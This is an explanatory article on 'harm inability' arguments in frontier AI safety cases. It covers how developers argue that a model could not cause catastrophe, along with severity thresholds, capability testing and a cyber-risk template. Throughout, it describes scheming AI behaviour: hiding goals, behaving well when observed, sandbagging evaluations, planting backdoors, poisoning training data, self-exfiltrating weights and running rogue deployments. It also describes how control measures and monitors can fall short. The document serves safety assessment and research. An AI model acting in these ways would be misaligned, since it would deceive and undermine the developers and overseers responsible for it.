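# Harm Inability Arguments: Showing That an AI Model Could Not Cause a Catastrophe Even If It Tried

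## What does a harm inability argument claim?

A harm inability argument is the claim that an AI model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried to and nobody tried to stop it. This is plainly true of some models, such as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that could write passable English and do very little else. If someone had put it on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power and told it to attack a power grid, it would only have written a few paragraphs about power grids. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-2 as its example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Reaching that conclusion requires no knowledge of the model's aims or of how closely its owner monitors it. The argument is much harder to make for models that write software and work for hours unattended.

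### The basic concepts

Much of the worry concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code, sending messages and using other software, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this capacity to act directly on the systems they connect to. An agent working inside a company may have access to the company's code and internal messages, and it may take far more steps than anyone has time to check.

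A model is misaligned when its objectives differ from the ones its developers intended. (Words like "objectives" and "tries" are shorthand here for behaviour that pushes steadily towards some outcome, and imply nothing about whether the model has a mind.) Developers can find and correct open misalignment, but scheming is harder to deal with. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as AI systems covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. A scheming model would hide its aims and abilities, behave well when observed, and act when the risk of detection was low or the gain was worth the risk. It would also follow multi-step plans, which distinguishes scheming from an isolated bad response. Earlier writers used the word for a strategy that a model might adopt during training. Balesni and colleagues also apply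 it after training, because a model could begin to scheme while in use.

One of their examples is an agent that helps build its successor and slips corrupted data into the training set. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a similar danger, in which a model that writes large amounts of critical code for an AI developer or a government might plant security flaws or manipulate decisions. Anthropic adds that a model could do such damage without a lasting hidden goal, since innocent mistakes in a high-stakes setting could also cause it.

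A harm inability argument is normally part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them. The practice grew out of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that following design rules did not push developers to assess the safety of the whole system. Every safety case has objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which sets out the conditions under which the case holds. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Critics of safety cases say that they can give false assurance, because an adequate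 one is hard to write and review.

Control measures are safeguards a developer puts around a model in case it tries to do harm, such as software that monitors its output, limits on what it can access, and staff who review suspicious actions. Control is separate from alignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but sufficient safety measures might also keep an unaligned one under control.

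### Three factors and the arguments that lower them

Balesni and colleagues organise the possible arguments by splitting the probability of disaster into three factors:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme)

An unacceptable outcome is any outcome the developer has committed to ruling out. The probability covers the model's entire lifecycle, including training, testing and use inside the developer's company, since a scheming model could do damage before its public release. P(can scheme) is the chance that the model is able to reason strategically about its situation and pursue goals covertly. P(will scheme, given that it can) is the chance that a model with this ability also has misaligned goals and tries to pursue them covertly. The last factor is the chance that the attempt leads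 to the unacceptable outcome.

The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability. A model that schemes must be able to scheme, so P(can scheme) multiplied by P(will scheme, given that it can) is the probability that the model schemes. Multiplying this by the remaining factor, the probability that scheming leads to harm, gives the probability of harm from scheming. No probability exceeds one, so the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. A developer who shows that one factor is tiny has therefore shown that the whole risk is at least as small. Balesni and colleagues think any figures used today would very likely be miscalibrated, and they offer the formula mainly to organize the reasoning.

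| Argument | Factor it lowers | Why the factor is low |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | P(can scheme) | The model lacks the reasoning or the awareness of its situation that scheming takes |
| Alignment | P(will scheme, given that it can) | Tests would have exposed a scheming model before release, or the training was unlikely to produce one |
| Harm inability | P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme) | The model lacks the ability to do the harm, even with no safeguards in place |
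| Harm control | P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme) | The safeguards would stop the model |

A developer who relies on harm inability can thus assume that the model can and will scheme, and still argue that it could not cause a catastrophe. This is a considerable advantage, because evidence about what a model will do when free to choose (its propensities) is much weaker than evidence about what it can do. Balesni and colleagues say that no safety case can currently rest mainly on alignment, since researchers do not agree on how to make a strong alignment argument or on whether one is possible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also distinguish ability from inclination, and treat both as conditions for humans losing control of AI systems. In February 2026 they made an inability claim about a whole generation of models, judging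 that the systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

Scheming inability and harm inability are easy to confuse, but either can hold without the other. A model might work out that deceiving its developers would serve its goals, yet be too poor at hacking or sabotage to cause serious harm. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (October 2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview was already capable of basic scheming, though a person reading its output could spot it. A simple scheming inability argument therefore no longer worked for that model, but it was still unclear what harm the model could do.

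A model may also be able to cause harm but unable to scheme. For example, a malicious person could train it to insert flaws into code under certain conditions, and it would do so without devising a plan of its own. A scheming inability argument therefore needs the extra assumption that a model unable to scheme will not cause the harms in question by some other route. Balesni and colleagues list three ways to support that assumption. One is a harm inability argument, which shows that the model could not cause the harm even after such training.

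### Leaving the safeguards out

Harm inability and harm control lower the same factor, but only harm control relies on safeguards. Harm inability is the stronger claim because a model that fails at a task when nobody interferes will also fail when somebody does, while a model that fails under close monitoring might succeed once the monitoring stops.

Balesni and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented example in which an AI company wants an agent to prepare training data for other models. Testers simulate the job and instruct the agent to corrupt the data. It succeeds about half the time, so the company cannot claim harm inability. The company then adds monitoring and human review, and after several rounds of redesign the estimated chance of a successful attack falls below one per cent. The judge in the example accepts a harm control argument on that basis. The agent is as capable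 as before, so the case for its safety now depends on the monitoring.

A developer relying on harm control has to establish several further things. The people who attack the safeguards in testing must be better at it than the model is, and they need a real incentive to find flaws that may delay a product. Human reviewers have to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, must stay secret, since anyone who copies them can run the model without any of the safeguards.

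A harm inability argument does not depend on safeguards around the model. Clymer and colleagues describe inability as holding even if the developer has published the model's weights. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the model without auditing a monitoring system, a staff rota and a security department.

A harm inability claim can still hold after the model is stolen, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further or attach better tools to it, and may end up with something more capable than the model the developer tested. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to show a margin of safety, a wide gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. If the margin is thin, these changes could make the model dangerous even if the claim was true when the developer tested it.

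### Absolute and deployment-limited versions

The claim described so far is that the model could not do the harm in any realistic setting. Balesni and colleagues also allow a version limited to one deployment. In their example, a company uses a model with superhuman powers of persuasion only as a classifier, a program that reads an input and returns a label such as "spam" or "not spam". The model has no space to write out its reasoning, and it cannot talk people into things just by choosing a label.

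The limited version covers models that the absolute version cannot, but it loses much of what made harm inability attractive. A thief who stole the persuasive model could let it write freely, and so could the company if it later found a better use for the model. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to specify which changes in the system or its use would call for a new case. The limited version is also close to harm control. Clymer and colleagues count isolation, where a model can reach the world only through a few monitored channels, as a control measure, and confining a model to a few labels is similar. The limited version is most convincing when the restriction is part of the job and the model cannot loosen it. Balesni and colleagues warn that arguments from missing tools or access become difficult for highly autonomous systems, which might obtain them without anyone intending it.

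Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows how easily the two versions can be confused. Its main claim, that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing misaligned objectives, sounds absolute but depends on human oversight. The supporting argument is that severe harm would require both situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and that the model falls short. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the need for such stealth rests on the premise that people under ordinary workplace supervision cannot cause severe harm. On that premise, an AI model under similar supervision would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause it.

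The reviewers also dispute the premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. It took only access to a privileged channel and a failure of ordinary checks. The reviewers also could not tell how far the "internal deployment" in the safety case extended. It might have meant some of Google DeepMind's staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. This is a serious gap because the argument depends on the setting.

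### Where the idea comes from

Clymer and colleagues were the first to set out this family of arguments systematically, in March 2024. They divided it into four categories, which they explain with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the word of a credible AI adviser.

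Clymer and colleagues' inability category is broader than harm inability because it also covers people who use a model to do harm. Balesni and colleagues exclude human misuse and divide inability into scheming inability and harm inability. Their alignment arguments correspond roughly to Clymer and colleagues' trustworthiness category, and they have no counterpart to the deference category.

The reasoning is older than its name. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues observed that system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, "arguably already make inability arguments". Balesni and colleagues likewise found that developers relied mainly on inability to suggest that their current systems could not cause catastrophic harm. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, says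 that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly arguing from inability. The institute wanted the argument written out so that critics could find the exact step they disputed and see where it might fail for later models. Written-out arguments of this kind are still scarce. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and noted that developers do not currently supply safety cases for their models that such a customer could build on.

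None of the 2024 papers predicted that developers could rely mainly on inability for long. Clymer and colleagues expected them to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, reasoning that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities along with the useful ones. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* fits that forecast. It put the risk of misaligned autonomous actions at "very low, but not completely negligible", based on the combination of Claude Opus 4's capabilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it.

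## Which harms have to be ruled out, and how severe must they be?

To show that a model could not cause a catastrophe, a developer first has to decide what counts as one. A model able to shut down one company's computers for a day may be unable to shut down a national power grid, so the same test results can support an inability claim under one definition and refute it under another. The financial thresholds alone differ by a factor of more than a hundred across the definitions that governments and AI companies use, and several definitions contain no figures.

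### How large a harm counts

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, sets the lowest thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

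OpenAI's threshold is much higher. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 falls between the two thresholds. The insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies about $5.4 billion. Lawyers might dispute how much of that was property damage, but if a model could cause a loss of this size on purpose, its developer could not claim inability under a $1 billion threshold. The developer could still claim it under OpenAI's threshold, which requires a loss dozens of times larger.

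Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and gives no numerical threshold. The company deals with SB 53's thresholds in separate documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) refers to harm at "severe scale" without specifying a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

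The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, gives no figure either. It uses the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Companies that sign define their own risk levels in terms of what a model can do, and they must include at least one level that the model has not reached. This requires a claim much like an inability claim, but about a level the company has defined itself.

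A definition of catastrophe without figures makes it hard for a reviewer to prove a developer wrong. But figures are less exact than they look, because nobody can safely test whether a model could do $1 billion of damage. The developer has to translate the figure into abilities that testers can check, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Two developers could agree on the figure and still disagree about which abilities a model would need to do that much damage.

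### Harm that comes later

Sabotage is hard to fit into a definition based on deaths in a single incident. If a model corrupted an AI company's safety research, nobody would be hurt that day, but the company might later release a more powerful model, wrongly believing it was safe.

Anthropic therefore measures sabotage by its effect on the chance of a later disaster. It gives priority to sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by a very large amount, for example by half, from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. The added expected harm (probability multiplied by the size of the harm) would be half the expected harm of the original risk. This is why Anthropic considers sabotage nearly as serious as the catastrophes it might lead to.

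No experiment can measure such a change in probability. Balesni and colleagues give examples of unacceptable outcomes that come much earlier than the catastrophe itself, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data unnoticed, or gaining the ability to run code unmonitored during a high-stakes deployment. Testers can stage events like these. But a model might manage either of them and still never cause a disaster, so ruling them out is a stronger claim, and fewer models will qualify. If tests show that the model can cause one of these events, the developer can argue instead that it can't carry out the later steps, but must then produce evidence about those steps.

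Reversibility also matters. OpenAI tracks a category of harm only if, among other conditions, the damage would be immediate or beyond repair. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats. If someone discovers poisoned training data in time, the company can discard it and train again. It may have no way to recall a model that has copied itself to computers elsewhere, so a single successful attempt could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

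Anthropic has also changed which causes of harm it counts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the August report leaves out the honest mistakes that the February one included, and objects that incidental harm can be just as serious. This change matters less for a harm inability argument than for an argument about a model's goals. A model that could do the damage by accident could also do it on purpose, so a successful inability argument rules out both.

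### Harms from misuse and harms from scheming

Developers originally listed most of the harms they test for because people might use a model to cause them. A terrorist might ask a model for help with a weapon, a criminal might ask for help with hacking, and a government might use one to spread propaganda. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, had until then come into force mainly to address high-stakes human misuse.

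Balesni and colleagues keep these harms on the list because a scheming model might pursue the same ends by itself. They add sabotage of AI systems, sabotage of AI research and targeted high-stakes persuasion. These three are dangerous mainly because of the access a model gets when an organisation deploys it.

Anthropic's list of sabotage routes has changed little over time. The 2025 pilot report had nine, as METR (2025), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, set out in its review. By February 2026 Anthropic had dropped one, leaks that sabotage the developer. The August report keeps the other eight:

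1. Broad sandbagging on safety research, where the model quietly does worse work than it could.
2. Targeted undermining of particular safety research.
3. Backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system, planted in code for a later misaligned model to use.
4. Poisoning of the data used to train later models.
5. Self-exfiltration, where the model copies its own weights out of the company and operates independently.
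6. A persistent rogue deployment inside the company, where the model keeps running without permission.
7. Undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. Undermining decisions within major governments.

The first four would do little direct damage. They matter because they could weaken the checks on a later model or give it an advantage, so an inability claim about them also depends on a forecast of what later models will be like.

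Anthropic does not include cyberattacks among its core catastrophic threats. Mowshowitz finds this odd, but accepts that there is an argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough. SB 53 sets a lower threshold, under which a cyberattack that a model carried out unsupervised would count if it did more than $1 billion of property damage. The choice of severity threshold therefore also affects which harms a developer has to consider.

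| Harm | Who assesses it | Example of a threshold | Do developers still claim inability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meaningful help to a novice (OpenAI) | Not for Anthropic's strongest models, which have safeguards instead |
| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI | Substituting for scarce human expertise (Anthropic) | Yes, with substantial uncertainty |
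| Cyberattack | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, AI Security Institute | Breaking into many well-defended critical systems without human help (OpenAI) | Not for serious break-ins; catastrophe is a separate question |
| Persuasion | Google DeepMind | Substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI (Anthropic) | Mainly for full automation |
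| Sabotage | Anthropic | A rise of half or more in the chance of a global catastrophe | In part, alongside monitoring |
| Escape and self-copying | Anthropic, AI Security Institute | No common threshold | In part, alongside security measures |

### Biological and chemical weapons

Developers separate known weapons from new ones. For known weapons, they worry that a model could supply the expertise that an individual or small group lacks. For new ones, they worry that a model could help a team that already has experts make something far deadlier than past weapons or diseases.

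Anthropic relies on safeguards for known weapons. In February 2026 it rated the risk as very low but not negligible. Its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, ran behind classifiers that blocked dangerous requests and answers, and Anthropic vetted the users it exempted from these classifiers. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the threshold for help with known weapons.

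Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The lapse would have been harmless if the models had been unable to help with a weapon.

For novel weapons, Anthropic's case has rested mainly on inability. In February it judged that Opus 4.6 could neither help well-resourced groups produce such weapons nor give novices enough assistance to develop them. The only safeguard it listed for this threat was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. It rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". This was a worse rating than it gave known weapons, even though its models were further from the threshold for novel ones. Novel weapons could do much more damage, and Anthropic had little else to rely on if its judgement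 was wrong.

Anthropic has since changed the threshold. Mowshowitz notes that the new version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

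The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience practical tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

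The trial is weaker evidence of inability than this result suggests. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The trial also used models from mid-2025, and the ones on sale in late 2026 are considerably stronger.

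There is a further difficulty in using such a trial for a harm inability argument, because it measures help to a person. Researchers call this uplift:

uplift = P(success, for a person with the model) − P(success, for the same person without it)

A harm inability argument about scheming needs the probability that the model succeeds when no person shares its aim, rather than the uplift it gives to people. A model could give a great deal of uplift and still be harmless alone, because the person does the physical work and supplies the laboratory and the money. A model that gives novices little uplift could also succeed without them. Novices may fail because they ask poor questions or handle equipment badly, while a model acting for itself might hire a skilled technician who did not know what the work was for.

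The trial is still relevant to a model acting alone, because it suggests that practical laboratory skill was a serious obstacle in 2025, and a model without a body would have to get around it. But the trial did not test whether a model could do so by recruiting people or using automated equipment. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the highest level for biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention.

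### Persuasion

Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs on the list. OpenAI removed it from its tracked harms in April 2025. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own list that September, and reported in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. The EU code covers manipulation of both large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. Balesni and colleagues consider both, and one of their examples is a model that convinces its developer's leadership to weaken safety testing.

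*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which nearly 77,000 members of the public in the United Kingdom talked with 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade. The researchers also varied the models' size, training and instructions, and whether the models had personal information about the participant.

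Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Personal information made little difference. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they initially disagreed with the statement. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

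These are large effects for a short conversation, but causing a catastrophe through persuasion would be much harder. Participants had no stake in the answer and could change their minds without consequences. An executive deciding whether to cancel a safety test would have colleagues who objected and a reputation to lose. On the other hand, a model working inside a company could keep trying for months and would know a lot about the people it worked with. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether targeted persuasion could lead to a catastrophe.

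With extra training, a small model that anyone could download became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, which shows why a developer needs a margin of safety.

### Automated AI research

Faster research does no harm by itself, but Anthropic's February report gives two reasons to worry about it. If people remain in control, rapid progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the AI systems doing the research have dangerous goals, they could cause a catastrophe themselves. AI research is the most important case because it could quickly produce models with the other abilities in the table. A threshold for automated research is therefore an early warning that a company can cross before any harm has occurred.

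OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their thresholds mostly in terms of the work a model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level requires fully automated AI research, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has one level for AI that substantially accelerates progress and another for AI that can replace any team of its AI researchers at similar cost.

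Anthropic's threshold, in the version in force since July 2026, is based on the speed of AI progress (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). It is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating the work rather than from more computing power or other inputs. The speed-up depends on how many copies of a model the company runs and how well its staff use them, so tests of the model alone cannot show that it is below the threshold.

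Confidence in the inability claim fell during 2026. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low and said Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate such work. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. It also misread some detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities, so METR also relied on past trends and a little information from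 Anthropic. By September, METR was relying less on its own tests to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 than on background knowledge and material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk as low and acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. At that rate, a company makes a year's progress in about six months and three days, instead of the six months it would take at exactly two. The difference doesn't matter for safety in practice, but it can determine whether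 a model officially stays below the threshold.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) recounts a companion study of Anthropic's position in October, which found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

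The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from about 1.3 to 3, and a value at the lower end would be well short of Anthropic's threshold. Outsiders can also do little to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

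A developer can have crossed an early-warning threshold while the risk of catastrophe is low, because doubling the speed of research that people still direct is much less dangerous than handing the research over to AI entirely. But it can no longer reassure anyone by saying that its models contribute little to AI research. It has to claim that they cannot do the research without people, and to support that claim it needs tests that the best models still fail. METR had already run short of such tests by June. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

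## How does a failed test become evidence that a model cannot do harm?

A failed test shows that a model could not do one task under one set of conditions. A harm inability argument must support the much broader claim that the model could not cause a catastrophe by any route. Nobody can safely test this directly, so developers test smaller, safer tasks and use the results to argue that the model could not carry out the harmful act.

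### From the harmful act to a set of tests

Balesni and colleagues break most tests of dangerous capabilities into four steps:

1. Draw a capability graph, a map of the abilities that the harmful act requires and of how they depend on one another.
2. Choose tasks that measure each ability on the map.
3. Run the tasks, and turn the results into a probability that the model can do each one.
4. Combine these into a single probability that the model can carry out the harmful act.

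Suppose the act is autonomous replication, in which a model obtains computing power and uses it to keep copies of itself running without human help. A simple graph might have this act at the top and three abilities beneath it: renting a server, earning the money to pay for it, and getting a working copy to run on it. Each of these depends on more basic abilities. To earn money, for instance, the model has to open an account and find paid work. The arrows in the graph never form a loop, so a tester can start with the most basic abilities and work up to the act.

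Some abilities, such as renting a server, are easy to turn into tasks because it is clear whether the model succeeded. Others are harder to test, such as the ability to mislead researchers. For this, Balesni and colleagues suggest having the model write either an accurate summary of a research paper or one that misrepresents the findings. A person who does not know which version they have gets five minutes with the original paper to decide whether the summary is accurate. The model passes if people consistently accept the false summaries. The test is inexpensive and harms nobody, but fooling one reader for five minutes is much easier than fooling a research team that works with the data for months.

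Testers rarely draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities, according to Balesni and colleagues. Someone still has to judge what the scores imply about the harmful act, but an outside reader cannot see their reasoning.

Clymer and colleagues describe a similar process from the attacker's side. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists the strategies a model or its users could follow if nothing restricted them. For each strategy, the team designs a proxy task, chosen so that a model that fails it could not carry out the strategy. In one example, the strategy is for a model to survive and make money on the internet until it has large financial resources, and the proxy task is to open an account by itself on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

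The model has to fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, meaning extra training on examples of people doing the tasks successfully. A model may fail at first because the instructions were poor or the format was unfamiliar. If it still fails after this training, it is more likely to lack the ability.

The developer must also defend three claims: that the fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model will stay incapable as it learns or people modify it, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the model and its users would be. If the red team missed a strategy, or the model deliberately underperformed, the model would still fail the test, but the conclusion that it cannot do harm would be wrong.

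### Why easy tasks make better evidence

A proxy task is most informative when the harmful act requires it and any model capable of the act could do the task easily. If a model cannot open an online account, it very probably cannot run an online business. But the ability to open an account is only weak evidence that it could run the business, because millions of people have online accounts and no business.

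To illustrate how large the difference can be, using invented figures, suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could carry out some harmful act. The developer can test the model with either an easy task or a hard one.

| | Easy, necessary task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable model fails | 2% | 60% |
| Chance that an incapable model fails | 70% | 99% |
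| Chance that the model is capable, if it fails | 0.7% | 13% |
| Chance that the model is capable, if it passes | 45% | 91% |

If the model fails the easy task, the developer can be almost certain that it is incapable of the harm. Failing the hard task barely changes the developer's opinion, since most capable models would have failed it too. Passing the easy task should worry the developer, but the model is still more likely than not to be incapable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging evidence by how far it moves a belief from where it started. By that standard, many failures on very hard tasks may be weaker evidence than one failure on an easy task.

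Developers have a reason to prefer hard tasks, because a model that fails its tests can go on sale sooner. Barrett and colleagues include this problem in a checklist for developers. In their example, a developer notices that its proxy task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

Few proxy tasks are necessary for the harm. A model that can't open a Mechanical Turk account might still earn money in some other way. Its failure is evidence that it can't earn money only if a model that fails at this task would probably fail at the alternatives too. This is often a reasonable assumption about people, who tend to be about equally good at similar tasks, but models can be very good at one task and surprisingly bad at a similar one.

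Easy tasks also stop being useful once models can do them. The developer then has to rely on harder tasks, and failing a harder task is weaker evidence that the model cannot do harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a series of versions of the same task, from very easy to nearly as hard as the real act. If a model can manage only the easiest versions, the gap between those and the real act roughly measures the margin of safety. Failing a single hard test doesn't show how large that margin is, because the model may have come close to passing.

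### The cyber inability template

The most detailed public example of such an argument is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the reasoning a developer would need in order to claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. The paper uses a standard notation from safety engineering with three main parts: claims about the world, evidence that supports the most specific claims, and arguments that explain why a lower claim or a piece of evidence supports the claim above it.

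Most of the arguments in the template use either decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can check with a similar, checkable one. For example, the developer replaces the claim that the model is bad at finding security flaws with the claim that it did badly on a set of flaw-finding tasks. Substitution makes a failed test evidence of inability, on the assumption that the tasks and test conditions are like those in the real world. The template states each such assumption as a separate claim.

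The table shows one branch from the top claim to a test result. Each claim supports the one above it if the assumption beside it holds.

| Claim | Assumption that links it to the claim above |
|---|---|
| Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | (This is the top claim) |
| The system would not make attackers more capable of known kinds of attack in any realistic setting, even without safeguards | A separate branch deals with new kinds of attack |
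| It would not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | The developer has identified the combinations of attacker, method and target that matter |
| It does not reach the apprentice threshold on a set of flaw-finding tasks | The tasks and the threshold reflect real-world skill, and the system also stays below the threshold for exploiting flaws |
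| It stays below the threshold in an automated test with a human overseer | The developer has also tested the other ways in which an attacker might use the system |
| The recorded score was below the threshold | The test ran without serious errors and brought out the system's full ability |

The third row is what Goemans and colleagues call a risk model, a combination of a type of attacker, a method of attack and a target. They advise developers to start with the risk models that need the least skill, because an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. The same reasoning favours easy proxy tasks.

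The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a common hacking exercise in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. A program can mark the result, because the player either finds the string or does not. The flaw-finding tasks range from locating a known flaw from a short description to discovering complex flaws that existing tools miss.

A score on these tasks means little without human baselines, the scores of people of known ability on the same tasks. The template ranks attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. A technical non-expert might be a data analyst who knows little or nothing about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. A cybersecurity apprentice has the same budget and time but one to three years of professional experience. The developer has both groups attempt the tasks with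 only internet search to help them, or asks experts to estimate the groups' scores, and then uses the apprentices' score as the threshold.

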